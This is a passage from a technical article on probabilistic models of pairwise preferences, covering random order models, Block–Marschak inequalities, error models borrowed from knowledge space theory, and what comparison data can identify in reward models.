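With six items, the triangle inequalities can all hold even when no mix of rankings fits the data. Suppose raters compare the old and new versions of three articles. They always prefer the new version of one article to the old version of a different article, and they split evenly on every other comparison, including the old and new versions of the same article. Every set of three versions satisfies the triangle inequalities, but no ranking consistent with the unanimous preferences can place the old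 version above the new one for two articles. If it did so for articles 1 and 2, it would have to place old 1 above new 1, new 1 above old 2, old 2 above new 2, and new 2 above old 1, which is a cycle. Each ranking therefore places the old version above the new one for at most one article, so the shares of rankings that do this for articles 1, 2 and 3 can add up to at most 100 percent. The even splits require a share of 50 percent for each article, or 150 percent in total.

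If a1, a2 and a3 are the old versions and b1, b2 and b3 the new ones, the example violates the fence inequality:

p(a1,b1) + p(a2,b2) + p(a3,b3) − (the sum of p(ai,bj) over the six cases where i and j differ) ≤ 1.

*Weighted graphs defining facets* (Doignon, Fiorini and Joret, 2008) reports that two groups, one studying optimization and the other choice, discovered such inequalities independently. The inequality needs three separate pairs of options, six options in all, so it cannot appear with only five.

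Many more kinds of inequality appear as options are added. Six options require 910 inequalities and seven require 87,472. Eight options form only 28 pairs but require at least 488,602,996 inequalities. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) knew of no complete list for eight options when they wrote *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*.

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any number of options, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a short proof. For pairs, the condition applies to any list of questions with a guessed answer to each, allowing repeats. If raters follow a random order model, the expected number of correct guesses cannot exceed the most that any single ranking would make correct. The guesses "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" give the triangle inequality, because no ranking makes more than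 two of them correct. Conversely, if the choice probabilities pass this test for every list, some distribution over rankings fits them. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many lists, and *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that some of the resulting conditions are redundant. A finite number would be enough, but Stoye explains that finding them amounts to finding the sides of the polytope.

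There is probably no fast way to check whether choice probabilities fit the random order model. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) prove in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* that this check is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses the linear ordering problem, which is also NP-hard. In that problem, each pair of options carries a reward for ranking it one way rather than the other, and the task is to find the ranking with the largest total reward. A fast way to tell whether a point lies in the polytope would give a fast way to find that ranking.

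### Choices from menus of every size

The problem becomes much simpler if raters also choose from larger menus. Let P(a,S) again be the probability that the rater picks a from the menu S. In the random order model, this is the total probability of the rankings that place a above everything else in S. Adding an option to the menu therefore cannot increase the probability that the rater picks a. This property is called regularity.

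The Block–Marschak inequalities go further. For every menu S and every option a in it, they require that

K(a,S) = the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) P(a,T) over all menus T that contain S

is never negative, where |T| is the number of options in T. To calculate K(a,S), start with P(a,S), subtract the probability of choosing a from each menu with one extra option, add it back for each menu with two extra options, and so on.

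Suppose there is a fourth answer, D. Raters pick A from {A,B} 60 percent of the time, from {A,B,C} 50 percent, from {A,B,D} 50 percent, and from all four answers 45 percent. Then

K(A,{A,B}) = 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.05.

This number is the probability that C and D both rank above A and A ranks above B. Adding C lowers the probability of choosing A by ten percentage points, which must come from rankings that place C above A and A above B. Adding D also lowers it by ten points. Adding both lowers it by only 15, so the two groups of rankings must overlap by five points. In general, K(a,S) is the probability that everything outside S ranks above a and everything else in S ranks below it.

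If raters picked A from all four answers only 35 percent of the time, K(A,{A,B}) would be −0.05. No distribution over rankings could produce these choices, because C and D can each take at most ten points from A, or 20 together, and here they would have taken 25. Checking regularity alone would not reveal the problem, because A's share still falls every time the menu grows.

### Falmagne's theorem

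The inequalities are necessary, as shown above, and in 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that they are also sufficient. If the choice probabilities for every menu satisfy all the Block–Marschak inequalities, some distribution over rankings produces them. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik later reached the same result without knowing of Falmagne's proof, as Saito recounts.

With three options, the inequalities directly give the distribution over rankings. Suppose the raters in the running example also choose from all three answers at once and pick A 50 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 10 percent. For each menu of two answers, K is the probability of a single ranking.

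| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B's share against C, minus B's share of three: 60 − 40 | 20% |
| A, C, B | C's share against B, minus C's share of three: 40 − 10 | 30% |
| B, A, C | A's share against C, minus A's share of three: 80 − 50 | 30% |
| B, C, A | C's share against A, minus C's share of three: 20 − 10 | 10% |
| C, A, B | A's share against B, minus A's share of three: 60 − 50 | 10% |
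| C, B, A | B's share against A, minus B's share of three: 40 − 40 | 0% |

This is one of the two mixtures that the pairwise percentages alone could not tell apart.

With more options, one inequality can cover several rankings, so the proof must divide its total among them. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) describes an elegant way to do this, which Samuel Fiorini published in 2004. It uses a graph with a dot for every set of options, including the empty set, and an arrow from each set to every set formed by adding one option to it. Each route from the empty set to the full set adds the options one by one, which gives a ranking from worst to best. An amount K(a,S) flows along the arrow that adds a to complete the set S.

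Because the choice probabilities for each menu add up to 1, one unit flows out of the empty set, and the flow into each intermediate set equals the flow out. The Block–Marschak inequalities ensure that no flow is negative. We can then find a route with positive flow on every arrow, subtract the smallest of those flows from each arrow on the route, and make that amount the probability of the corresponding ranking. Repeating this until no flow remains gives a distribution over rankings that reproduces every choice probability. With four or more options, choosing different routes can give different distributions.

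The next table compares the number of inequalities needed for pairs alone with the number of Block–Marschak inequalities, which is n × 2^(n−1) for n options. The counts for pairs include the inequalities that require each probability to lie between 0 and 1.

| Options | Rankings | Inequalities for pairs alone | Block–Marschak inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
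| 6 | 720 | 910 | 192 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 | 448 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 | 1,024 |

The random order model takes more inequalities to describe for pairs alone than for all menus. The polytope for pairs is a projection of the polytope for all menus, and in many dimensions a projection can have far more sides than the original. Davis-Stober and colleagues therefore propose working with the polytope for all menus. A set of pairwise probabilities fits the model if we can fill in probabilities for all the larger menus without breaking a Block–Marschak inequality. A computer can search for these probabilities even if raters were never offered the larger menus.

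This makes the problem smaller but still hard, because the number of unknowns more than doubles with each extra option. One of the programs Chang and colleagues wrote can handle up to 35 options on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also applied their methods to choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and found that neither model's choices fit any distribution over rankings.

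### What the model costs and when it suits the data

A distribution over the rankings of n options has n! − 1 free parameters. For ten options, the random order model has 3,628,799 free probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model has nine free scores. Ten options form only 45 pairs, so pairwise data can rarely determine the distribution over rankings, although they can show whether at least one distribution fits.

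The random order model is also poor at predicting comparisons that nobody has made. In the running data, A is chosen over B 60 percent of the time, and so is B over C. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 69 percent for A over C, whereas the random order model allows anything from 20 to 100 percent.

One simplification is to assume that there are only a few rankings. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of groups, each with its own ranking, that together explain a table of pooled pairwise percentages. In its example with four options, option 1 beats each of the others 90 percent of the time, options 2 and 3 tie, and both beat option 4 90 percent of the time. The best single ranking is 1234, but the percentages also fit a population in which 50 percent rank the options 1234, 40 percent rank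 them 1324, and 10 percent rank them 4321.

A single ranking would hide such a minority, though the percentages don't prove that it exists. They fit equally well with a population in which nobody holds the reverse ranking and 30 percent of people hold the ranking 1234, 50 percent 1324, 10 percent 4123 and 10 percent 2314.

The random order model suits pooled answers from many raters who each have a clear ranking but disagree with one another. It also suits a single rater whose criteria shift, such as someone who sometimes cares most about accuracy and sometimes about brevity. Linear orders do not allow indifference, so if raters may report no preference, researchers can use other kinds of order, such as the semiorder of the tea drinker. This adds still more parameters, because four options have 24 linear orders but 183 semiorders.

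The model is less suitable when raters make mistakes, because it attributes every choice to a genuine preference. Mistakes can lead even a rater with a fixed ranking to produce choice probabilities that no distribution over rankings fits. Suppose a rater always ranks A above B and B above C but answers wrongly 10 percent of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 30 percent of the time when comparing A with C, perhaps because that comparison is harder to read. Then p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, but the sum can be at most 2 under any distribution over rankings.

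## Models of an underlying preference reported with errors

A rater who always prefers A to B and B to C can still misread a question or press the wrong button. These models therefore separate the rater's actual preferences, called the preference state, from the rater's answers. Each pair of options has an error rate, the probability that an answer contradicts the preference state. Much of the mathematics comes from educational testing, where the hidden state is what a student knows.

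### Knowledge states

In knowledge space theory, a student's knowledge state is the set of problems the student has mastered. Doignon and Falmagne use "problem" to mean a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, rather than one particular equation. The knowledge structure is the collection of states that can occur.

Some problems are prerequisites for others, so not every set of problems can be a state. Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, give the example of two sums, 2 + 3 and 1/2 + 1/3. Anyone who can add the fractions can also add the whole numbers, so no student has mastered only the second sum. In an example with five problems, Stefanutti, de Chiusole and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Basic Local Independence Model to Polytomous Data*, show how prerequisites leave 12 possible states out of 32 sets.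 Beginning algebra may have 650 types of problem and many millions of states, but Doignon and Falmagne report that a test that adapts to the student's earlier answers can find the student's state in 25 to 35 questions.

Doignon and Falmagne add two conditions that make sense in teaching. First, if one state contains another, a student can get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one problem at a time. Second, if a student in the smaller state is ready to learn some problem, a student in the larger state either already knows it or is ready to learn it. Together, these conditions imply that the structure is closed under union, which means that combining any two states gives another state. This is useful in practice because a short list of states can then generate all the others.

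### Careless errors and lucky guesses

A test shows the student's answers but not the student's state. The basic local independence model (BLIM) connects the two. Let K be the set of problems the student has mastered and R the set the student answers correctly. For each problem q, β(q) is the probability of a careless error, a wrong answer to a mastered problem, and η(q) is the probability of a lucky guess, a right answer to a problem the student hasn't mastered. If π(K) is the share of students in state K, then

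P(R) = the sum of π(K) × P(R | K) over all states K.

The term P(R | K) is the probability that a student in state K gives the answers R. To calculate it, multiply together one factor for each problem on the test:

| Has the student mastered q? | Is the answer right? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 − β(q) |
| Yes | No (careless error) | β(q) |
| No | Yes (lucky guess) | η(q) |
| No | No | 1 − η(q) |

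In an example from Stefanutti and colleagues, a student has mastered problems a, c and d out of five, but answers a, b and c correctly. The student must have made a careless error on d and a lucky guess on b, so

P(R | K) = (1 − β(a)) × η(b) × (1 − β(c)) × β(d) × (1 − η(e)).

If the probability on every problem is 10 percent for a careless error and 20 percent for a lucky guess, this comes to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 1.3 percent.

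Multiplying the factors is valid only under local independence, which means that once a student's state is known, the answer to one problem doesn't help predict the answer to another. Across a whole class, the answers are still related, since a student who can add fractions can also add whole numbers. Researchers usually also require β(q) + η(q) to be less than 1, so that mastering a problem makes a right answer more likely.

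### From problems to comparisons

We can adapt the BLIM to preferences by replacing problems with comparisons and the knowledge state with a preference state. This adaptation is not an established method in machine learning.

No answer to "A or B?" is right for everyone, so careless errors and lucky guesses both become answers that contradict the rater's own preference. In the simplest version, each pair has a single error rate e(a,b), whichever of the two options the rater prefers. If the possible states are rankings, the probability of a set of answers R is

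P(R) = the sum over rankings K of π(K) × (the product of e over the pairs where R contradicts K) × (the product of 1 − e over the pairs where R agrees with K).

If every error rate is zero, this gives the same choice probabilities as the random order model. If one ranking has all the weight, the rater has a settled preference and every inconsistency is an error. Between these extremes, let π(a,b) be the share of raters who truly prefer a to b. Then

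p(a,b) = (1 − e(a,b)) × π(a,b) + e(a,b) × (1 − π(a,b)).

If every error rate is 10 percent, the running data (60, 60 and 80 percent) imply that 62.5 percent of raters truly prefer A to B, 62.5 percent prefer B to C and 87.5 percent prefer A to C. The errors pull each observed percentage toward 50. A different error rate would imply different true shares, so these three percentages alone don't determine the error rate.

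Local independence and error rates carry over to preferences, but closure under union does not. The union of the rankings ABC and CBA contains both "A over B" and "B over A". A union can also fail when the preferences don't conflict directly. If one rater only prefers A to B and another only prefers B to C, the union is not transitive unless we add "A over C". In education, closure under union reflects the idea that knowing more never prevents a student from learning something new, but a rater who comes to prefer A to B can't also prefer B to A.

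Swapping two adjacent options in a ranking changes the answer to only one comparison, so ABC and BAC differ only on A against B. A single error can therefore make a rater with one ranking give the same answers as a rater with another.

### How often a consistent rater answers in a cycle

Suppose a rater's true order is ABC, and the rater errs on each pair independently with probability 10 percent. The rater compares each of the three pairs once, so there are eight possible sets of answers.

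| Wrong answers | What the answers look like | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | ABC | 72.9% |
| A–B | BAC | 8.1% |
| B–C | ACB | 8.1% |
| A–C | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 8.1% |
| A–B and B–C | Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B | 0.9% |
| A–B and A–C | BCA | 0.9% |
| B–C and A–C | CAB | 0.9% |
| All three | CBA | 0.1% |

Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, and misreports each preference independently with probability 0.1. The answers form a cycle 9 percent of the time, although the rater's preferences are transitive. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A takes one error, while the reverse cycle takes two, so the first is nine times as common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both directions are equally likely. Some researchers have taken a surplus of cycles in one direction as evidence of intransitive preferences, but such errors can produce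 the same surplus.

The same calculation applies to any three options in a longer ranking. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, so a rater with a fixed ranking and a 10 percent error rate would produce about 11 cycles on average. The chance of answering all 45 comparisons without an error is less than 1 percent.

Errors can also hide a cycle. If a rater's true preferences were cyclic, the same error rate would make the answers look transitive 27 percent of the time.

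### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model has the same structure as the BLIM, but he designed it for preferences. The model assumes that a person has one true preference for each pair at any moment, and that each pair has its own error rate. Errors can have causes such as misreading the problem, forgetting the decision or pressing the wrong button.

The model also allows cyclic preference states, so researchers can estimate how common they are. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds. X pays 15, 15 or 3, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. If the lotteries are played independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always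 chose the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore have truly intransitive preferences.

To separate errors from changes of mind, researchers ask the same question twice within a short session. The model assumes that true preferences stay fixed during a session but may change between sessions. Let p be the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers X to Y, and let e be the error rate for this pair. Then

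P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(Y both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The last formula doesn't contain p, so we can work out the error rate from the share of reversals alone. With an error rate of 10 percent, people reverse their answers 18 percent of the time, which is close to the share in the experiment described by Loomes and colleagues. If all the reversals in that experiment were mistakes and every pair had the same error rate, the error rate would be about 10 percent.

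With three pairs, each presented twice, there are 64 possible sets of answers per session. The model has only ten free parameters: three error rates and seven probabilities for the eight possible preference states. It therefore cannot fit many of the possible distributions over the 64 sets, so data can show that it is wrong.

In this model, errors are independent, but a person's answers within a session are correlated because they reflect the same true preference. Suppose a person truly prefers X in half of the sessions, answers the same question twice in each session, and makes errors 10 percent of the time. The person then picks X half the time overall, but picks it both times in 41 percent of sessions. If the person drew a fresh ranking for every question, as some versions of the random order model assume, that figure would be 25 percent.

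Birnbaum tested this with 22 people, who each answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, reversals tended to be more common between sessions further apart, and this trend was statistically significant for 15. Slowly drifting preferences would explain the trend, but drawing a new ranking for every question would not. Fourteen of the 22 showed evidence of changing their true preferences. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, which is relevant to a long dispute about how to test transitivity.

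Thurstone's Case V assumes that error rates depend on how far apart two options are in value. Birnbaum objects to this assumption for much the same reason that the child's bicycles are a problem for single-score models. He treats Case V as a special case of his model in which the person has a single fixed ranking.

Distinguishing an error from a change of mind requires assuming that preferences stay fixed within a session. If someone's preference really changed between two questions asked a few minutes apart, the model would count the change as an error.

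### States that differ by one pair

Neither the BLIM nor the basic true-and-error model explains how a person came to have a preference. Falmagne and Doignon developed a theory in which preferences form one pair at a time. The theory requires that a person be able to move between any two preference states through a series of other possible states.

A family of preference relations is well graded if, whenever two of them differ by k ordered pairs, we can get from one to the other in k steps. Each step must add or remove one pair and lead to another relation in the family. Linear orders are not well graded. To get from ABC to BAC, we have to remove "A over B" and add "B over A", and the first step leaves A and B unordered.

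Partial orders solve this problem because they are transitive but can leave some options unranked. Three options have 19 partial orders. One contains no preferences, six contain a single preference, three put one option above the other two, three put two options above the third, and six are complete rankings. We can get from ABC to CBA in six steps by removing A over B, B over C and A over C, then adding C over A, C over B and B over A. Every relation along the way is a partial order.

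The pairs that we can remove from a state without leaving the family form its inner fringe, and the pairs that we can add form its outer fringe. For partial orders on three options, some examples are:

| Current preferences | Inner fringe (removable) | Outer fringe (addable) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | All six ordered pairs |
| A over B only | A over B | A over C, C over B |
| A over both B and C | A over B, A over C | B over C, C over B |
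| Ranking ABC | A over B, B over C | None |

We can't remove A over C from the ranking ABC because A over B and B over C imply it. In a ranking of ten options, we can remove only the nine adjacent pairs out of 45. In education, the outer fringe is useful because it contains the problems a student is ready to learn next.

Semiorders, such as the tea drinker's preferences, are also well graded, but their fringes can differ. Suppose someone prefers A to B and has no other preferences among A, B, C and D. Adding a preference for C over D gives a partial order but not a semiorder. In a semiorder, A's score would have to exceed B's, and C's would have to exceed D's, by more than the threshold. The higher of A's and C's scores would then exceed both B's and D's by more than the threshold, so the semiorder would also have to include a preference for A over D or for C over B.

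### Tokens of information

In Falmagne and Doignon's theory, a person starts with no preferences and receives small pieces of information, called tokens, from sources such as advertisements and conversations. A positive token, which conveys that x is preferable to y, adds that pair to the person's preferences if the pair is in the outer fringe. A negative token, which conveys that x is not preferable to y, removes the pair if it is in the inner fringe. Otherwise, a token has no effect.

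For example, someone with the ranking ABC would ignore the message that A is not preferable to C. The message could have an effect only after the person had dropped the preference for A over B or for B over C. Someone with few preferences is therefore easier to influence than someone with a complete ranking, who responds to fewer messages.

Tokens arrive at random times, and each kind has a fixed probability. The next state depends only on the current state and the next token, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Let t⁺(x,y) be the probability that a token is the positive one for x over y, and t⁻(x,y) the probability that it is the negative one. In the long run, the probability of a state R is proportional to

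(the product of t⁺(x,y) over the pairs in R) × (the product of t⁻(x,y) over all other ordered pairs of distinct options).

To see why, let S be the state formed by adding one pair (x,y) to R. The formulas for the probabilities of R and S are the same except that R has the factor t⁻(x,y) where S has t⁺(x,y). A person in R moves to S with probability t⁺(x,y), and a person in S moves back with probability t⁻(x,y). The probability of R times t⁺(x,y) therefore equals the probability of S times t⁻(x,y). In a large population distributed according to these probabilities, equal numbers of people move from R to S and from S to R, so the distribution stays the same and is the chain's stationary distribution.

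Suppose positive tokens for A over B, A over C and B over C are each twice as common as the matching negative tokens, while positive tokens for the three opposite preferences are each half as common as their matching negative tokens. If having no preferences has a weight of 1, the ranking ABC has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and CBA has a weight of 1/8. The weights of all 19 partial orders add up to about 32.1, so in the long run 25 percent of people rank the options ABC and 3 percent have no preferences.

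If every negative token became four times as common relative to its positive counterpart, the figures would be 3 percent for ABC and 27 percent for having no preferences. Falmagne and Doignon suggest that negative campaigning could have this kind of effect, leaving many voters uninterested or uncommitted.

In one special case, a state's probability is multiplied by the same factor for each pair on which the state differs from a central preference relation. Colin Mallows proposed a similar distribution for rankings in 1957. In an earlier version of the token theory, by Falmagne alone, people eventually reach complete rankings and then move only among them, so their long-run choices follow a random order model.

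### The 1992 presidential election

In *A stochastic model of preference change*, Regenwetter et al. (1999) tested a version of the token theory on survey data from the 1992 US presidential election. In the survey, 2,032 people rated George Bush, Bill Clinton and Ross Perot from 0 to 100, once before the election and once after it. Regenwetter et al. kept only the order of each person's ratings, including ties, which gives 13 possible states.

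In this version, tokens concern single candidates rather than pairs. A token may convey that a candidate is the best, not the best, the worst or not the worst. For example, a voter who ranks Perot first, Bush second and Clinton third might receive a token that Perot is not the best. The voter would then rank Perot and Bush equal, both above Clinton.

The estimated token probabilities suggested that negative campaigning played a major role and that both Democrats and Republicans received a lot of contradictory information about Perot. After the election, Republicans became less favorable to both Bush and Perot. But nobody observed the tokens, so these conclusions about the campaign depend on the model.

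In *Stochastic applications of media theory*, Falmagne, Hsu and colleagues (2008) also applied the 19-state version, which adds or removes one pair at a time. Six of these states can't appear in the ratings. For example, a voter who rates Bush above Clinton can't rate Perot equal to both. The researchers therefore added a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer from a hidden state, much as the BLIM does. A voter whose hidden state is the one in this example reports Bush above both rivals, Clinton below both rivals, or a three-way tie. The fit was acceptable, but worse than with the 13-state version.

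The models fitted well only when Democrats, Republicans and Independents each had their own token probabilities, and fitted extremely poorly when everyone had the same ones.

Hsu shows in *The tune in-and-out model* that the 13-state version was also flawed, because it underestimated how many people ranked the candidates in the same order in both surveys. The proposed fix lets voters "tune out", which freezes their preferences until they tune in again. Falmagne and colleagues found that this greatly improved the fit of both versions, and that Independents were the most likely to tune out and Republicans the least. However, the researchers tested the fix on the same survey data that had revealed the flaw, so these results don't show how well it would predict another election.

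### When errors are not independent

Stefanutti, Anselmi and colleagues (2025), in *The BLIM, the DINA, and their polytomous extensions*, call local independence the most important assumption of the BLIM. For the rater with the true order ABC, it greatly affects how often the answers form a cycle. If the error rate on each pair is 10 percent and errors are independent, the rater answers in a cycle 9 percent of the time. If the errors instead come from lapses of attention that last through all three questions, the rater answers CBA 10 percent of the time and never answers in a cycle. At the other extreme, if the rater gets only A–C wrong on 10 percent of occasions and only A–B and B–C wrong on another 10 percent, each pair still has an error rate of 10 percent, but the rater answers in a cycle 20 percent of the time.

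Dependence between errors can also distort estimates from repeated questions. Suppose a rater has an error rate of 10 percent but remembers and repeats the first answer on half of the repeated questions. The reversal rate falls from 18 to 9 percent, and the formula for reversals then gives an error rate of about 5 percent.

Noventa and colleagues distinguish two ways to model dependence between answers. One rules out some hidden states, as when nobody can add fractions without being able to add whole numbers. Transitivity does this for preferences by ruling out cycles. The other leaves every state possible and changes the probabilities of the answers, which would suit a rater whose attention lapses for several questions in a row. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) takes a related approach, sorting people into hidden classes but letting the answers within each class depend on one another.

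The source of the dependence can be hard to identify from the data. Suppose 90 percent of answer sets follow the ranking ABC and 10 percent follow CBA. Perhaps everyone prefers ABC but sometimes gets all three questions wrong, or perhaps a tenth of the raters prefer CBA and nobody makes errors. One round of questions can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people again later could help, because a minority with a stable preference would repeat its answers, whereas occasional lapses would affect different people each time.

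The BLIM also assumes that the error rate for a problem is the same in every state. Heller (2023), in *Special issue on knowledge structures*, describes an analysis of data from millions of users of ALEKS, a teaching system based on knowledge space theory. Careless errors and lucky guesses varied systematically with how difficult a problem was relative to the student's state. Error rates in preference comparisons could easily vary in a similar way. A rater who ranks A first and B last may compare them more reliably than a rater who ranks them next to each other, but the simple model gives both raters the same error rate for that pair.

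De Chiusole has proposed a way to test whether error rates depend on the state. *An extension of the basic local independence model to multiple observed classifications* allows error rates to differ between known groups of people. A preference model could similarly use separate error rates for experts and casual raters, but this would not help if error rates vary with people's rankings within a group.

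### Related work in machine learning

Researchers have applied parts of this theory to language models, though not to pairwise preferences. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses knowledge space theory to examine whether models that solve a mathematical problem can also solve its prerequisites. If a model solves the problem but not its prerequisites, its correct answer may have come from surface-level pattern matching.

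*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) is closer to preference learning. It studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. The method assumes that the verdicts on different criteria are independent once the quality of the answer is known. To check this, the researchers compare the correlations that the fitted model doesn't explain with those in simulated data where the assumption holds. They set the threshold for flagging a pair of criteria so that 5 percent of a rubric's pairs would be flagged even if the assumption held.

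A similar check could work for the preference version of the BLIM, but only if the same rater compared several overlapping pairs, preferably with some repeats. If each rater made only one comparison, the data would give a single percentage for each pair, which we could not use to tell errors from disagreement between raters. The number of possible rankings is another obstacle, as it is for the random order model. The model is therefore better suited to a small set of answers that the same people compare repeatedly than to a large collection of isolated comparisons.

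## Checking what the data can identify

At least three accounts fit the data in the running example exactly (60 percent for A over B, 60 percent for B over C and 80 percent for A over C). Every rater may rank the answers ABC but make many mistakes, or raters may make no mistakes but differ in their rankings, as in either of the two mixtures compared earlier.

| Account | Rankings | Error rates (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Raters who like A best | Raters who like C best |
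|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | ABC 100% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 100% | 0% |
| First mixture | ABC 40%, ACB 20%, BAC 20%, CBA 20% | None | 60% | 20% |
| Second mixture | ABC 20%, ACB 30%, BAC 30%, CAB 10%, BCA 10% | None | 50% | 10% |

Someone choosing one answer to publish would want to know whether A is every rater's favorite or the favorite of only half of them. More comparisons of the same three pairs would not show which is true, so it helps to work out what data are needed to estimate a model's parameters before collecting any.

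### What fixes a score

In a single-score model, adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores. The unit of those gaps comes from the assumed noise. A choice probability of 60 percent corresponds to a gap of 0.253 in Thurstone's model and 0.405 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the gaps and the noise both double, every choice probability stays the same, which makes groups of raters hard to compare. Suppose experts choose A over B 90 percent of the time and casual raters 60 percent. The experts may see a bigger difference between A and B, or they may see the same difference and judge it more consistently. If the experts' gaps are larger by the same factor for every pair, comparing more pairs can't distinguish these explanations.

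We know even less if the link function is unknown. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and A beats C 80 percent. Under any increasing link, the gap between B and C is wider than the gap between A and B. But it could be 10 percent wider or ten times as wide, because some increasing link fits these win rates in each case.

The comparisons must link all the options. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, we can raise the scores of A and B together by any amount without affecting the fit. The data then don't show whether A is better than C. Comparing B with C would link the two pairs. Linking n options requires comparing at least n − 1 different pairs.

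### When a finite best fit exists

Even when the pairs link all the options, a data set may have no best-fitting scores. Suppose raters compare D only with A, five times, and choose D every time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 between their scores gives this result a probability of 53 percent, and a gap of 5 gives it 97 percent. Widening the gap always raises the probability, so no finite score for D maximizes the likelihood.

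To check for this problem, draw an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. A finite best fit exists, and is unique apart from the common shift, exactly when we can follow arrows from any option to any other. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, calls this condition strong connectivity of the comparison graph. The condition fails whenever we can split the options into two groups such that no option in one group has lost to an option in the other. The data in the running example meet the condition because each answer has beaten both of the others at least 20 times.

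This is a problem of sample size, not of identifiability. If A has a 3 percent chance of beating D, A will eventually win a comparison as more data are collected, and D's estimated score will become finite. Until then, researchers can add a penalty for extreme scores, but the penalty then determines the gap between D's estimated score and A's.

### Comparisons within prompts

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then r(x,y) + c(x) fits the comparisons equally well, whatever number c(x) we choose for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, there are 4,000 scores, but the comparisons can determine only 3,000 independent differences, because the four scores for each prompt can all shift by the same amount.

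These shifts don't change the ranking of answers to a given prompt, but they matter if we want to know whether the model answers one prompt better than another. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a data set that never compares poems with code. A reward model trained on it will still score every poem and every program, but the comparisons provide no basis for saying that a particular poem is better than a particular program.

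A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, which can link prompts that raters never compared. For example, it may learn to penalize spelling mistakes by the same amount everywhere. This link depends on an assumption about the network.

Shared weights can also be unidentifiable. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) examines this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It analyzes how small parameter changes would affect the score difference in each compared pair. If some combination of changes leaves all those differences the same, the comparisons can't identify that combination.

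Suppose a score adds one weight for each correct fact and another for each hundred words. If the better-informed answer in every pair has one more correct fact and is 100 words longer, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. Even if raters care only about facts, a model that rewards only length would fit just as well. Comparing answers of equal length but with different numbers of correct facts would separate the two weights.

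### Shares of rankings

For three options, the random order model has five free ranking probabilities, but the pairs provide only three percentages, which limit those probabilities without determining them. In the running data, the share of raters with the ranking ABC must be between 20 and 40 percent, and the share with CBA is always exactly 20 points lower. The share whose favorite is A must be between 40 and 60 percent, with 20 to 40 percent for B and at most 20 percent for C, so A might be well ahead of B or only tied with it. Asking raters to choose their favorite from all three answers supplies the two missing numbers.

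With four options, even choices from every possible menu may not be enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives an example with four transport policies: high-speed rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c), and bike lanes (d). A city has polled voters on every menu of policies and found a mixture of four voter types that fits the results. The table shows this mixture and the two most extreme other mixtures that fit equally well.

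| Type of voter | Ranking | Fewest suburban commuters | Mixture found | Most suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | abcd | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Incrementalists | badc | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Suburban commuters | abdc | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Urban commuters | bacd | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Everyone here ranks rail and buses above the other two policies, so the polls identify only the share of voters who prefer a to b and the share who prefer d to c, both 5/8. Suburban commuters are the voters with both preferences. They make up at least 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 1/4 of voters, and could make up as many as 5/8 if the two groups overlap completely. Because the polls give only totals for each menu, and not how the same person answered two different questions, a city couldn't tell whether a new policy for suburban commuters would help a quarter of voters or more than half. If the city recorded each voter's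 answers to both questions, it could count the suburban commuters directly.

### The swaps behind the ambiguity

We can get from one column of the table to another by swapping parts of rankings. If two rankings have the same options in their top k places, perhaps in a different order, we can cut both below place k and exchange the lower parts. With k = 2, abcd and badc become abdc and bacd. If we take equal weight from the two old rankings and split it equally between the two new ones, each upper and lower part keeps the same total weight. The choice from a menu depends only on the upper part if the menu includes any of the top k options, and only on the lower part otherwise, so no choice probability changes.

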